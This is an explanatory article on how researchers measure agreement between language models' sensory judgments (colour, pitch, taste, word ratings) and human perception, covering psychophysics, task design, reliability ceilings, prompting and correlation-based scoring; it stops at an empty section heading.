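# Whether language models' sensory judgments match human perception, and how the match is measured

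## What is compared, and why a model trained on text might agree with people

Research on sensory judgments in language models compares how people and AI systems answer questions about the senses, such as how similar two colours look, how close two tones sound, or how strongly a word calls up a smell. People answer from experience, while the AI systems in most of this work have only text to go on. Researchers measure how closely the two sets of answers agree and often call this agreement "alignment", a word that elsewhere in AI research concerns a model's goals. Most of the well-known results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023 and which newer systems have long since overtaken. The methods come from experimental psychology and are much older than the models.

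### What the model receives

A language model is a program that splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and predicts which token is likely to come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. The model answers a question by predicting one token after another. A text-only model learns only from writing, while a multimodal model also takes in images or sound. According to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), most multimodal systems turn images and audio into tokens before a language model at their core processes them.

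A text-only model therefore needs a written substitute for a colour. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's models lines such as "Color one: #FF0000. Color two: #A020F0. Rating:" and had them fill in a number from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar). The strings are hex codes, which web designers use to specify screen colours. Their three pairs of characters set the strength of the screen's red, green and blue light, in that order, from 00 (none) to FF (full). The first code is pure red, and the second, which mixes a lot of blue with a fair amount of red and a little green, looks purple to people.

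A model could produce a sensible rating by doing arithmetic on the codes, by linking each code to a colour name and drawing on what people write about red and purple, or by reproducing figures from a colour study in its training text. The rating looks the same in every case, so a good rating alone is not enough to determine how the model reached it.

### How psychologists map a sense

Psychophysics is the measurement of how physical stimuli relate to what people experience. Gustav Fechner named the field in 1860, building on Ernst Heinrich Weber's experiments with touch. Weber had found that the smallest difference a person can notice is a roughly constant fraction of the starting amount. Someone who needs 2 extra grams to notice a change from 100 grams will need about 20 extra grams to notice a change from 1,000. Psychologists call that ratio, 0.02 in this example, the Weber fraction.

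Thresholds of this kind show how finely a sense discriminates, but not how its qualities relate to one another. To study that, psychologists ask people to judge similarity. The classic data are Gösta Ekman's from 1954, which Groenen and van de Velden (2004) reprint in full in *Multidimensional Scaling*. Ekman had 31 people judge all 91 pairs of 14 colours, ranging from violet light with a wavelength of 434 nanometres to red light at 674. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), violet and yellow (584 nanometres) scored 0.98, while violet and red scored 0.84. People therefore judged violet to be more like red than yellow, although red is much further from violet in wavelength.

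Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. It places each colour as a point and moves the points until the distances between them fit the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible. In its basic form, it minimises the sum of (δ − d)² over all pairs, where δ is the judged dissimilarity of a pair and d is its distance on the map. Ekman's colours form a circle, the colour wheel. *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering* (Shepard, 1980) describes a family of such methods, which recover psychological structure using only pairwise similarities or how often people confuse one item with another.

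Musical pitch has a more complex shape. A straight line from low to high explains why neighbouring tones sound alike. But Shepard argued in *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch* (1982) that it cannot explain why listeners who hear tones as music find some tones that are further apart especially similar, most clearly those an octave apart (a doubling of frequency). His simplest solution was to wind the line into a helix. In the version illustrated in Acoustics Today (2010), the helix makes one turn per octave, so every D sharp lies near the D sharps above and below it.

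These shapes are useful for testing a model because the physical description does not contain them. Wavelengths and frequencies both run along a line, so a system that compared only the numbers would put violet and red at opposite ends. Hex codes provide a weaker test because they already contain part of the colour wheel. The code for purple, for example, includes a good deal of red.

### What an archive of text could contain

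How much of the perceptual world can anyone recover from language? Locke and Hume both wrote on versions of this question, and Marjieh and colleagues restate it as a thought experiment. An expedition reaches a distant planet to study how its inhabitants perceive things, but they are long gone and left only a huge archive of text. The explorers have to work out from the text alone which colours looked alike to the inhabitants and which tones sounded similar.

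A language model is in roughly the explorers' position with respect to us. Marjieh and colleagues conclude from this that whatever perceptual information a model recovers sets a lower bound on the amount in language. The true amount may well be higher, because the written record is only part of people's experience of language, and predicting the next word is presumably only part of how people learn from it. A model's failure to recover information proves much less, since the text might contain information that the model missed.

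One weakness of this argument is that training text may include published psychological data, such as Ekman's table, as well as everyday talk. A model that had memorised the table would score very well, but its score would show nothing about what ordinary language conveys. Marjieh and colleagues partly addressed this problem by collecting new human ratings for two of their six domains, pitch and spoken consonants, which no model could have read beforehand. Training on images raises a similar problem. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so its successes are not necessarily evidence of what a model can learn from text.

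There is good reason to expect a model trained on text to agree with people at least somewhat, because people write constantly about what they see, hear and taste, and words for similar things tend to appear in similar contexts. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to use this pattern. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. One group found that the embeddings of colour words are arranged in a way that resembles CIELAB, a standard colour space whose distances roughly follow perceived colour differences. Studies of blind people also support the expectation, because people born blind learn a good deal about how things look from language. However, as *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) notes, they can also build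 on touch and hearing, which a text-only model lacks.

More recently, in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave picture captions, without the pictures, to Qwen3, a family of text-only models, and had the model continue each caption. They used its internal states during the writing to find each caption's neighbours, meaning the captions it represented most similarly. They found each picture's neighbours in the same way, using a vision model trained on images without text, and counted how many neighbours the two models shared. A cue to "see" the caption raised the overlap with the vision model and lowered the overlap with a sound model, while a cue to "hear" did the reverse. The overlap with the vision model fell when they rewrote the continuations without sensory words. It also fell when they padded the captions with random visual words, which suggests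 that the effect depends on details that fit the scene. Text evidently carries enough information about appearance for a model to group scenes partly by how they look. The study did not compare these groupings with human judgments.

The main reason to expect limits is that people seldom write down what everyone can see, which linguists call reporting bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google Books. They asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours and compared the replies with word counts. Objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, had a colour word in front of them in 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. Text-only models of the time, including GPT-2, matched the skewed text more closely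 than they matched people's replies. Those models are tiny by present standards, but larger models are also trained on text by people who leave out the obvious.

Pictures do not remove the problem, because people write the captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found that captions rarely mention number, position, time order or what is absent, and that neither more data nor larger models closed the gap. Captions cover colour better. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions in one web-scale collection, against an estimated 0.1% for all the spatial prepositions they studied put together. A black shoe and a black horse are also roughly the same black, so a model that has images can learn the colour from one and apply it to the other. Good results for colour may therefore overstate how well models match human perception in general. Smell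 is likely to be harder, because in most of the 20 languages in one comparison that Xie and Alanwar cite, it is the sense that speakers find hardest to put into words.

Xie and Alanwar also note that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, while the human retina sends the brain about ten million. This gap matters more for some questions than for others. Ekman's whole colour wheel comes from 91 two-digit numbers, which text can easily hold. On Xie and Alanwar's account, text captures the relations among words but not the sensory content the words stand for. If that is right, questions about similarity are among the easiest for a text-only model, since they concern only relations. Whether bananas are yellow is a different kind of question, and Carter and colleagues report that embeddings that did well on the arrangement of colour words were not similarly successful with the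 colours of objects.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The claim that a model perceives colour as people do is too vague to test. Studies that seem to address it usually test one of three narrower claims: that the model gives the same answers as people, that its answers have the same structure, or that its internal states do.

To test whether a model gives the same answers as people, researchers ask both the same questions and compare the replies item by item, usually with a correlation. To test whether the answers have the same structure, they check whether the items stand in the same relations to one another. With colours, for example, a match would let someone lay the model's colour map over the human one and identify each colour from its position alone. Perfect agreement on every answer would guarantee the same structure, but real agreement is never perfect, so a model can match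 people well on one test and poorly on the other.

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) compared human similarity judgments of 93 colours with those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and with distances in the CIELAB colour space. Then they hid the colour labels and had an algorithm pair up the colours using only the pattern of similarities.

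| Compared with people | Correlation of judgments | Colours paired correctly without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |

A simple colour formula correlates with human judgments better than GPT-3.5 does and nearly as well as GPT-4. Without the labels, the formula does little better than chance, which is about 1%. A correlation of 0.7 can arise simply because both sets of judgments group reds with reds and blues with blues. The same gap appears outside the senses. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models agreed fairly well with people's ratings of individual sentences but markedly less well on how the sentences related to one another.

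Researchers can also study a model's internal representations, which its answers alone don't reveal. For any piece of text, a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each of its layers, and researchers can measure distances between hidden states much as they measure dissimilarity between ratings. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, did this for numbers, durations and lengths in two small open models, Llama and Mistral. In both, the hidden states were spaced roughly logarithmically, as Weber's law would suggest. But it seems a model can have this structure without relying on it much. When asked which of two quantities was larger, only Llama showed a human-like Weber fraction (0.20), and both models were at chance when comparing durations or lengths. Cacioli also altered the hidden states directly. Changes to early layers, where the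 logarithmic spacing was weakest, affected the models' comparisons, while changes to later layers, where it was strongest, had almost no effect.

For colour, the measured resemblance also depends on which layer is examined. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the resemblance between hidden states and CIELAB peaks in the early-to-middle layers. On two of its three datasets, the resemblance then falls by about 80% by the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next word.

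### Who uses the comparisons

Cognitive scientists have been interested in this comparison the longest. They disagree about whether the meaning of a word like "bitter" depends on sensory experience or can be learned from language alone. Text-only models are useful here because they have learned from language without sensory experience. Multimodal models don't isolate the effect of language, because they also train on data such as images or audio. These researchers care more about whether a model's judgments are structured like people's than about a high score.

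Other researchers hope to save money and time by using models in place of human raters. They need only the models' answers to match people's, but the match must be accurate and hold for items that nobody has rated yet. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) gives them reason for caution. "Alignment" in the title means the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit users' preferences. Nearly all studies that use models as substitute participants rely on models with that training, and the paper cites evidence that it narrows the range of opinions a model expresses and makes the model worse at predicting what people will say. That evidence comes from opinions and individual judgments, and the effect may be weaker for colours or tastes. Marjieh and colleagues, whose results did much to encourage this use of models, still advise researchers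 always to check a model's ratings against human data.

Designers of products that describe sensations have a more practical reason to care about the match. An assistant that helps someone choose a paint, wine or fabric without seeing, tasting or touching it has to describe that particular item accurately. A strong average correlation with human judgments over a standard set of stimuli doesn't ensure this.

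## Collecting comparable judgments from people and from a model

To compare a model with people, researchers need a task that both can do. A model that only reads text cannot look for a faint pattern or taste two flavours to tell them apart, so some of psychology's standard tasks suit it less well than others.

### The tasks

The most common task is to rate how similar two items are. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how easily this task carries over from people to models. The drawback is the number of questions, since researchers ask about every pair and n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ekman's 14 colours needed only 91 ratings, but the 360 photographs of rocks used in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) make 64,620 pairs.

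The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity does not behave like distance. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but people in his experiments rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Marjieh and colleagues assume that order makes no difference and compare one value per pair, so their method cannot detect differences caused by order.

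Some human data come from a different task, in which people identify one item at a time and the experimenter counts their mistakes. If listeners often take tone x for tone y, the two must sound alike. Marjieh and colleagues took their loudness and taste data from older experiments of this type and converted the counts into similarities with a standard formula:

s = √(p_xy p_yx / (p_xx p_yy))

Here p_xy is the proportion of people's answers that are y when the item is x, and p_xx is the proportion of correct answers for x. Suppose people mistake x for y 20% of the time and y for x 10% of the time, and correctly identify x 70% of the time and y 80% of the time. Then s = √(0.2 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.8)), or about 0.19. Two items that people could not tell apart at all would score 1.

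Dividing by the correct answers removes the effect of favourite answers. A taster who says "salt" whenever in doubt will often mistake other tastes for salt, but will also often identify salt correctly. Suppose the chance of answering y to x is proportional to b_y × s_xy, where b_y is the general popularity of the answer y and s_xy is the similarity between x and y, with every item having a similarity of 1 to itself. The popularities then cancel out of the formula, leaving only the similarity.

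Confusions are good for separating items that are nearly the same, such as the eight tones in the loudness data, which span only 3.5 decibels. They are of little use for comparing items that are far apart, because the formula gives a similarity of zero for any two that people never confuse. A text-only model can hardly do this task, since it reads "71.1 decibels" instead of hearing a tone. For loudness and taste, Marjieh and colleagues therefore had the models rate similarity and compared those ratings with similarities calculated from human confusions.

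Choices among three items avoid rating scales altogether. People pick the odd one out, which implies that the other two form the most similar pair. A widely used statistical model gives the chance that they keep i and j together as

P = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk)).

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the most similar pair stays together about two-thirds of the time. Researchers estimate the similarities by finding the values that make the observed choices most likely. How generously someone uses a scale doesn't affect this method, and a language model only has to name an item. But a single choice carries little information, and the number of possible triplets grows even faster than the number of pairs, so researchers usually ask about a random sample of them.

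Rating words takes only one question per word and sense. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) describes the Lancaster Norms, for which 2,625 people rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience the concepts behind nearly 37,000 English words through each sense. Each word received about 19 ratings. People and models can do this task with identical materials because both read the word. But the ratings measure how much a sense matters to a concept, not what the sensation is like, so "lemon" and "honey" could both get the top rating for taste even though they taste different.

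In a naming task, people see a colour and choose a word for it, which shows where one colour category ends and the next begins. Marjieh and colleagues used 330 colours and a list of 15 names. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) reversed the task by giving people a word, such as "carnation", and having them pick the best match among the 480 colours on the board of a party game.

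Threshold tests find the point at which an answer changes. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed models images of noise at many levels of contrast and asked whether each image contained a pattern. They fitted the curve P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β) to the share of "yes" answers, where c is the contrast, α sets the curve's position and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which the curve reaches 50%. Experimenters measure human thresholds in the same way. The test makes sense only for multimodal models, because a written description of a stimulus reveals its strength.

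### Reliability and the human ceiling

People disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers, so even an average of many ratings contains noise. To estimate how much, researchers split the raters at random into two halves, average each half separately and correlate the two sets of averages. This correlation, r, underestimates the reliability of the full averages because each half contains only half the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it to 2r/(1 + r), based on the fact that averaging twice as many ratings halves the variance of the noise.

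For the spoken consonants, Marjieh and colleagues report a corrected reliability of 0.63, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46 between the halves (2 × 0.46 / 1.46 ≈ 0.63). For pitch, the reliability was 0.95.

It is tempting to treat 0.63 as the best score that a model could get. But 0.63 is the correlation to expect between these averages and the averages of a second panel of the same size, and both panels are noisy. A model need not be. Write the human averages as T + e, where T is what an unlimited number of similar raters would give and e is the remaining noise. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from T:

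R = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

A model that reproduced T perfectly would have a correlation of √R with the human averages. This maximum is √0.63, or 0.79, for consonants and 0.97 for pitch.

Whether to compare GPT-4's score with the reliability or the ceiling depends on the question. GPT-4 scored 0.57 on consonants, close to the reliability of 0.63, so it predicted the panel's averages almost as well as a second panel would have. Marjieh and colleagues mean this when they describe GPT-4 as on par with human performance. But 0.57 is well below the ceiling of 0.79. Dividing 0.57 by 0.79 gives an estimated correlation of 0.72 with the noise-free ratings, so GPT-4 accounted for only about half of their variance. The ceiling is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the reliability runs from 0.53 to 0.73, which puts the ceiling between 0.73 and 0.85.

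A good model can match human judgments poorly when there are too few human ratings of each item. In the data that Sanders and colleagues used, most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, and all their models correlated only modestly with the ratings of individual pairs. Most of the models did much better when the researchers averaged the ratings by rock type. There were 30 types, and each comparison between two types combined 144 pairs of photographs. Sanders and colleagues also found that a map built from the ratings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted people's classifications of rocks better than a map built from the human ratings did. A likely reason is that the model's ratings were complete and less noisy.

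Choice tasks need a different kind of ceiling. In one standard test, people decide which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) puts the ceiling for this test at 83%, the rate at which people's choices are consistent. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues instead left out one person at a time and measured how far that person's colours were from everyone else's. This measures a typical individual's error, which a model could beat by learning the average.

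### Writing the prompt

Researchers have to decide how to present the stimulus to the model. They can give a colour as a hex code, a name or an image, and a tone as a frequency or a recording. Every substitute loses some information about the original stimulus. Ekman's participants saw light of a single wavelength, which no screen produces, so the hex codes that Marjieh and colleagues gave the models are approximations. When they replaced the codes with colour names, the two reddest lights both became "red", so the model could not distinguish them. In the pitch experiment, people heard tones with ten components, while the models received one frequency per tone.

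The notation used for a stimulus can also affect a model's answers. GPT-4 rated colour similarity about equally well from hex codes and from CIELAB coordinates, but it named colours less well from the coordinates. Marjieh and colleagues suspect that it learned colour names largely from web pages, where hex codes are common.

Researchers usually start with the question from the human study. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends reusing the original instructions and spelling out what each term means and how to use the scale, since a model may not share the researcher's assumptions. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) followed the Lancaster instructions and added only a request to answer with a number. Kriegmair and Wulff used a shorter version. They told the model that it was taking part in a psychology experiment, asked to what extent it experienced a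 concept through sight, and required a single number from 0 to 5. Taken literally, the question doesn't suit a system without eyes, so the model has to answer as a person would, but the prompt doesn't specify which person.

The lines of hex codes quoted earlier are only the end of the prompt that Marjieh and colleagues used for colours. The prompt starts with an explanation that people described pairs of colours with hex codes, followed by the question of how similar the colours in each pair are on the scale from 0 to 1. It then gives three examples, each with two codes and the similarity rating that people gave them, and finally the new pair with a blank for its rating.

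The worked examples ensure that the model replies with a number and show it how people use the scale, but they also reveal some of the human ratings it will be compared with. Marjieh and colleagues limited this by using the same three randomly chosen examples in every question, so the prompts revealed only 3 of Ekman's 91 ratings. When they gave GPT-4 pictures of the colours, however, they left out the examples and collected one rating per pair instead of ten. Any difference between its results with text and with pictures could therefore come partly from these changes in procedure.

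### One answer or many

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then picks one using a setting called temperature. At 0 the program always picks the most likely token, at 1 it samples according to the model's probabilities, and above 1 it picks unlikely tokens more often than it would at 1.

If a model gives a probability of 60% to a rating of 3 and 40% to a rating of 4, it will always answer 3 at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the average of many answers will approach 3.4, which also reflects the probability it gave to 4. Kriegmair and Wulff measured the benefit of averaging with ten open models and 14 sets of word ratings, five of them sensory. The mean of five answers at temperature 1 correlated more strongly with human ratings than one answer at temperature 0. The correlation rose by only 0.032 on average, but it rose in every model and every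 set of ratings.

Researchers who can see the probabilities can skip the sampling, multiply each possible rating by its probability and add up the results. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* includes this calculation, and Sanders and colleagues used a version of it for GPT-4o. They could not use it for their other models because the software running those models did not expose the probabilities. Researchers also cannot choose the temperature for some newer models. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano accept only a temperature of 1, and the documentation for Kimi K2.5 lists its temperature as fixed.

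Asking one model a hundred times is not equivalent to asking a hundred people, because people have different eyes, palates and habits, whereas one model's repeated answers differ only through random draws. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which concerns words such as "only" and "even", reports that a model's ratings hardly varied at any temperature from 0 to 2, because the model gave almost all its probability to a single answer. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), the word associations of three models always varied less than those of 100 people, and raising the temperature made the models' associations less typical of human ones. Both studies are about language, but the same problem should arise with sensory judgments.

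Kriegmair and Wulff's analysis also makes clear which errors repetition can remove. They describe the rating that model j gives to word i on attempt k as

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

where μ is the overall mean, τ_i is what the models agree on about the word, β_j is the model's tendency to rate everything high or low, ι_ij is its own peculiar view of that word, and ε_ijk is random variation. More attempts shrink ε. The tendency β shifts all of a model's ratings equally, so it has no effect on a correlation. But ι remains however often researchers repeat the question. It made up 14.3% of the variance in the sensory ratings on average, with the smallest share (9.7%) for taste. Averaging several different models should reduce it, provided that they do not share the same peculiarities.

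### How much wording, format and reasoning matter

Rewording a prompt can shift a model's ratings without changing their order much. When Sanders and colleagues had GPT-4o rate pairs of rocks from 1 to 9, it used low numbers more often than people did. They then told it to use the whole scale and to choose the middle when unsure, and its ratings spread out. The ratings from the two prompts still correlated at 0.923. They also produced nearly identical maps, because the type of multidimensional scaling used depends only on the order of the ratings. The rewording would matter more to someone using the numbers themselves in place of human ratings.

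Thresholds can be less stable when the question is reworded. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues asked small open models a question about patterns in 25 wordings. The InternVL2.5 models' answers changed a good deal with the wording, while LLaVA-1.5's were more consistent. But some of the rewordings change what is being asked. The images were filtered noise, so a careful person might well answer yes to "Is there a noise on the image?" and no to "Is there a motif on the image?"

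The performance of more recent models still depends on the form of answer requested. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named the direction of a colour cast correctly every time, but picked out the image with the correct white balance only 66.7% of the time. A researcher's impression of what the model can see would therefore depend on the format used. The benchmark scores answers against calculated colour values, so neither figure measures agreement with people.

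Even with a fixed list of answer words, models may use the same word differently. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models divide the colour wheel among colour names in different ways. The paper also tested how well models locate things in photographs. Switching the answer format between grid-cell names and pixel coordinates changed accuracy by 48.5 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, 15.5 for Google's Gemini and an insignificant 5 for GPT-4o. It also changed the ranking of some models. Rankings on colour questions could depend on the answer format in the same way, although location is not a sensory quality like hue.

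Step-by-step reasoning has had small and mixed effects on colour questions so far. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) ran a colour-dominance test on Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the 27-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 18.0% to 24.8%, but made no clear difference to the 9-billion-parameter version (22.2% without it and 21.4% with it).

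Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed 173 people and five models line drawings of objects, with anywhere from none to all of each object coloured in, and asked what colour the object was. They tried four prompts that made the models reason about a rule, such as how much of an object must be red before it counts as red. The models gave similar answers under all four, and these still differed from people's. When 20% of an object had its usual colour, every model named that colour in most cases, while about 70% of the human answers were "white". For plain shapes, which have no usual colour, the models' answers resembled people's. In one case, GPT-5-mini's reasoning gave a threshold of 50% and described the apple as mostly white, but its answer was "red".

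People's answers depend on procedure too. Nemitz and colleagues also asked their participants for a threshold. Those who answered before seeing the drawings said 60% on average, and those who answered afterwards said 52%. A model whose answers shift a little with question order may therefore be no less stable than people.

This evidence doesn't show how reasoning affects graded ratings, such as ratings of how similar two tones are. Kriegmair and Wulff switched reasoning off in the Qwen models they tested and kept it low in OpenAI's open models, because they wanted plain numbers. Results obtained this way may not apply to products that reason before they answer.

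### Triplet choices from 77 models

Most studies compare only a few models, which makes it hard to know why one matches people better than another. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave the same test to 77 open models. Their human data came from an earlier project, in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects. The researchers selected 128 of these objects, including a lion, a banjo and a waffle, and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third.

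The 128 objects form 341,376 possible triplets, so 35,000 questions cover only about a tenth of them. That is still enough to build a map, because the number of choices needed for n items in d dimensions grows roughly as n × d × log₂ n, which is about 26,900 for 128 items in 30 dimensions. Studdiford and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional map to each model's choices, rotated and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible, and calculated how much of the variance in the human map the model's map explained.

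In an analysis of all the models' features together, instruction tuning (later training in following instructions) best predicted a human-like map. Wider internal layers and the ability to handle longer texts also predicted one. Larger models generally did better (the correlation with the number of parameters was 0.45), but size added nothing once the analysis included the other features. Training on images made no difference by itself and was associated with slightly worse results in the combined analysis, although few models in the sample had such training. Several open models had more human-like maps than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scores far higher on standard benchmarks.

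Four models with published intermediate versions show the effect of later training more directly. Their maps explained 27% of the human variance on average before any instruction tuning, and 37% after training on people's preferences between answers. But in OLMo 7B, the figure fell from 36% to 24% in the final stage of training.

Instruction tuning may help partly because it makes models better at taking the test. A model that doesn't follow the instructions will choose more or less at random, and random choices produce a map with no clear structure, whatever the model has learned about lions. Consistent with this, how closely the models' maps resembled the human map correlated at 0.68 with their scores on an instruction-following benchmark. The benefit of instruction tuning is compatible with evidence that it makes models worse at predicting what individual people will say, because the human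 map pools millions of choices.

The study bears on sensory judgments only indirectly. Shape and colour may have influenced the human choices, but a lion and a mosquito are similar mainly because both are animals. The prompt asked about similarity without mentioning any sense. The models' maps were also less human-like for food and animals than for furniture and containers, which is not encouraging for taste and smell. A repeat with 213 emotion words gave broadly the same predictors, so the results are not limited to objects. A similar experiment with tones, colours or odours would be needed to show whether instruction tuning also helps with sensory judgments.

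### Which people to compare with

Researchers can only test how well a model matches the particular people they sample. Much of the newer human data comes from online platforms, which reach hundreds of raters cheaply but give researchers little control over screens, headphones or attention. Marjieh and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk to recruit 55 people for the pitch experiment and 64 for the consonant experiment. They admitted only people who passed a headphone check, and paid a small bonus to those who rated a few repeated pairs consistently. Their online colour-naming results agreed well with those of an earlier laboratory experiment, scoring 0.73 to 0.75 on an index where 1 means identical groupings.

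Alabau-Bosque and colleagues let 325 people play on their own phones and computers. They argue that human vision adapts to the tint of a screen much as it adapts to changes in daylight. This is plausible when people match words to colours, since a slightly warm screen will not make red look green, but it is less convincing when they compare two nearly identical shades.

Their results also show how much the raters' language can matter. Most of the participants spoke Spanish, and they overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor", although real tractors are more often red or green. A popular Spanish song is about a yellow tractor. A model that answered green would score lower because of the song, which has little to do with colour perception.

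Colour vision is easier to check. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues asked participants about it and excluded the nine who reported a deficiency, which changed the averages only slightly. For *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, the journal version of the colour study described earlier, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used an online form of the Ishihara test, in which people read numbers hidden among coloured dots. They averaged the ratings of 426 people with typical colour vision separately from those of 257 people with red-green colour blindness. Averaging both groups together could have produced a map that fitted neither.

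Averaging can also hide differences within a group. If half the raters find two flavours identical and the other half find them completely different, the average falls in the middle, which matches no one's judgment. Marjieh and colleagues compared models only with averages and left individual differences to later work. Averages are a sensible target for research on what language conveys about the senses in general, but they are a poorer guide to whether an assistant can describe a wine to a particular customer.

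## Scoring the agreement

Once people and a model have judged the same items, each set of judgments gives a dissimilarity matrix, with one number for every pair of items. Most studies compare the two matrices using a single score. Every such score ignores some of the differences between them, so a high score can suggest closer agreement than there is.

### Correlation over pairs

The usual method is to list the pairs in the same order for people and for the model and correlate the two lists. Pearson correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line:

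r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Here h and m are the human and model values for a pair, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages over all pairs. Adding a constant to all the model's values, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change r, so a model whose dissimilarities were all half the human ones would score 1.

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order of the values matters. Without ties, it simplifies to

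ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and N is the number of pairs. Marjieh and colleagues used Pearson and Kawakita and colleagues used Spearman, which is one reason not to compare their colour scores directly.

An invented example with four colours shows what these scores can miss.

| Pair | People | Model | Red and orange swapped | Green and blue swapped too | Warm or cool only |
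|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Green–blue | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Orange–green | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Red–blue | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Red–green | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Orange–blue | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| **Pearson with people** | | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| **Spearman with people** | | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

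The model orders the pairs as people do, except that red–blue and red–green change places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The next column contains the human values with red and orange exchanged throughout, as if a second model had confused the two colours. Its Spearman score is still 0.54, and its Pearson score is 0.91. The mistake barely lowers the Pearson score because the most extreme value, red–orange, is the same after the swap, and that pair contributes about two-thirds of the numerator in the formula.

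If the second model also confuses green and blue, both scores rise even though it now has all four colours wrong. Even a model that only separates warm colours from cool ones gets 0.83 and 0.90. A swap of two similar colours would be even harder to notice in a larger set. Among 93 colours, it would change only 182 of the 4,278 pairs, most of them by very little.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems through their dissimilarity matrices. Neuroscientists introduced it in 2008 to compare things that share no units, such as brain scans and computer models. When people and models rate pairs directly, correlating their answers is a form of RSA. If the data are ratings of single words or a model's hidden states, researchers first have to calculate the distance between each pair of items.

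Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because there is seldom good reason to expect a linear relation between the two sets of dissimilarities. But the choice may matter little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports that switching from Pearson to Spearman correlation barely changed the pattern of results across brain regions; the two versions correlated at 0.99.

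Ties are a bigger problem for Spearman. Nili and colleagues simulated data from a known model, and Spearman scored that model below two cruder ones that only sorted the items into categories. They recommend Kendall's τ_A in such cases. It checks, for every two pairs, whether both rankings put them in the same order. It then subtracts the disagreements from the agreements and divides by the number of checks. The six colour pairs allow 15 checks. The warm-or-cool model gets 8 right and leaves 7 tied, so it scores 8/15, or 0.53, while the first model scores 13/15, or 0.87. Language models that answer on a seven-point scale produce many ties, so this recommendation is relevant to them too.

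### Maps and rotations

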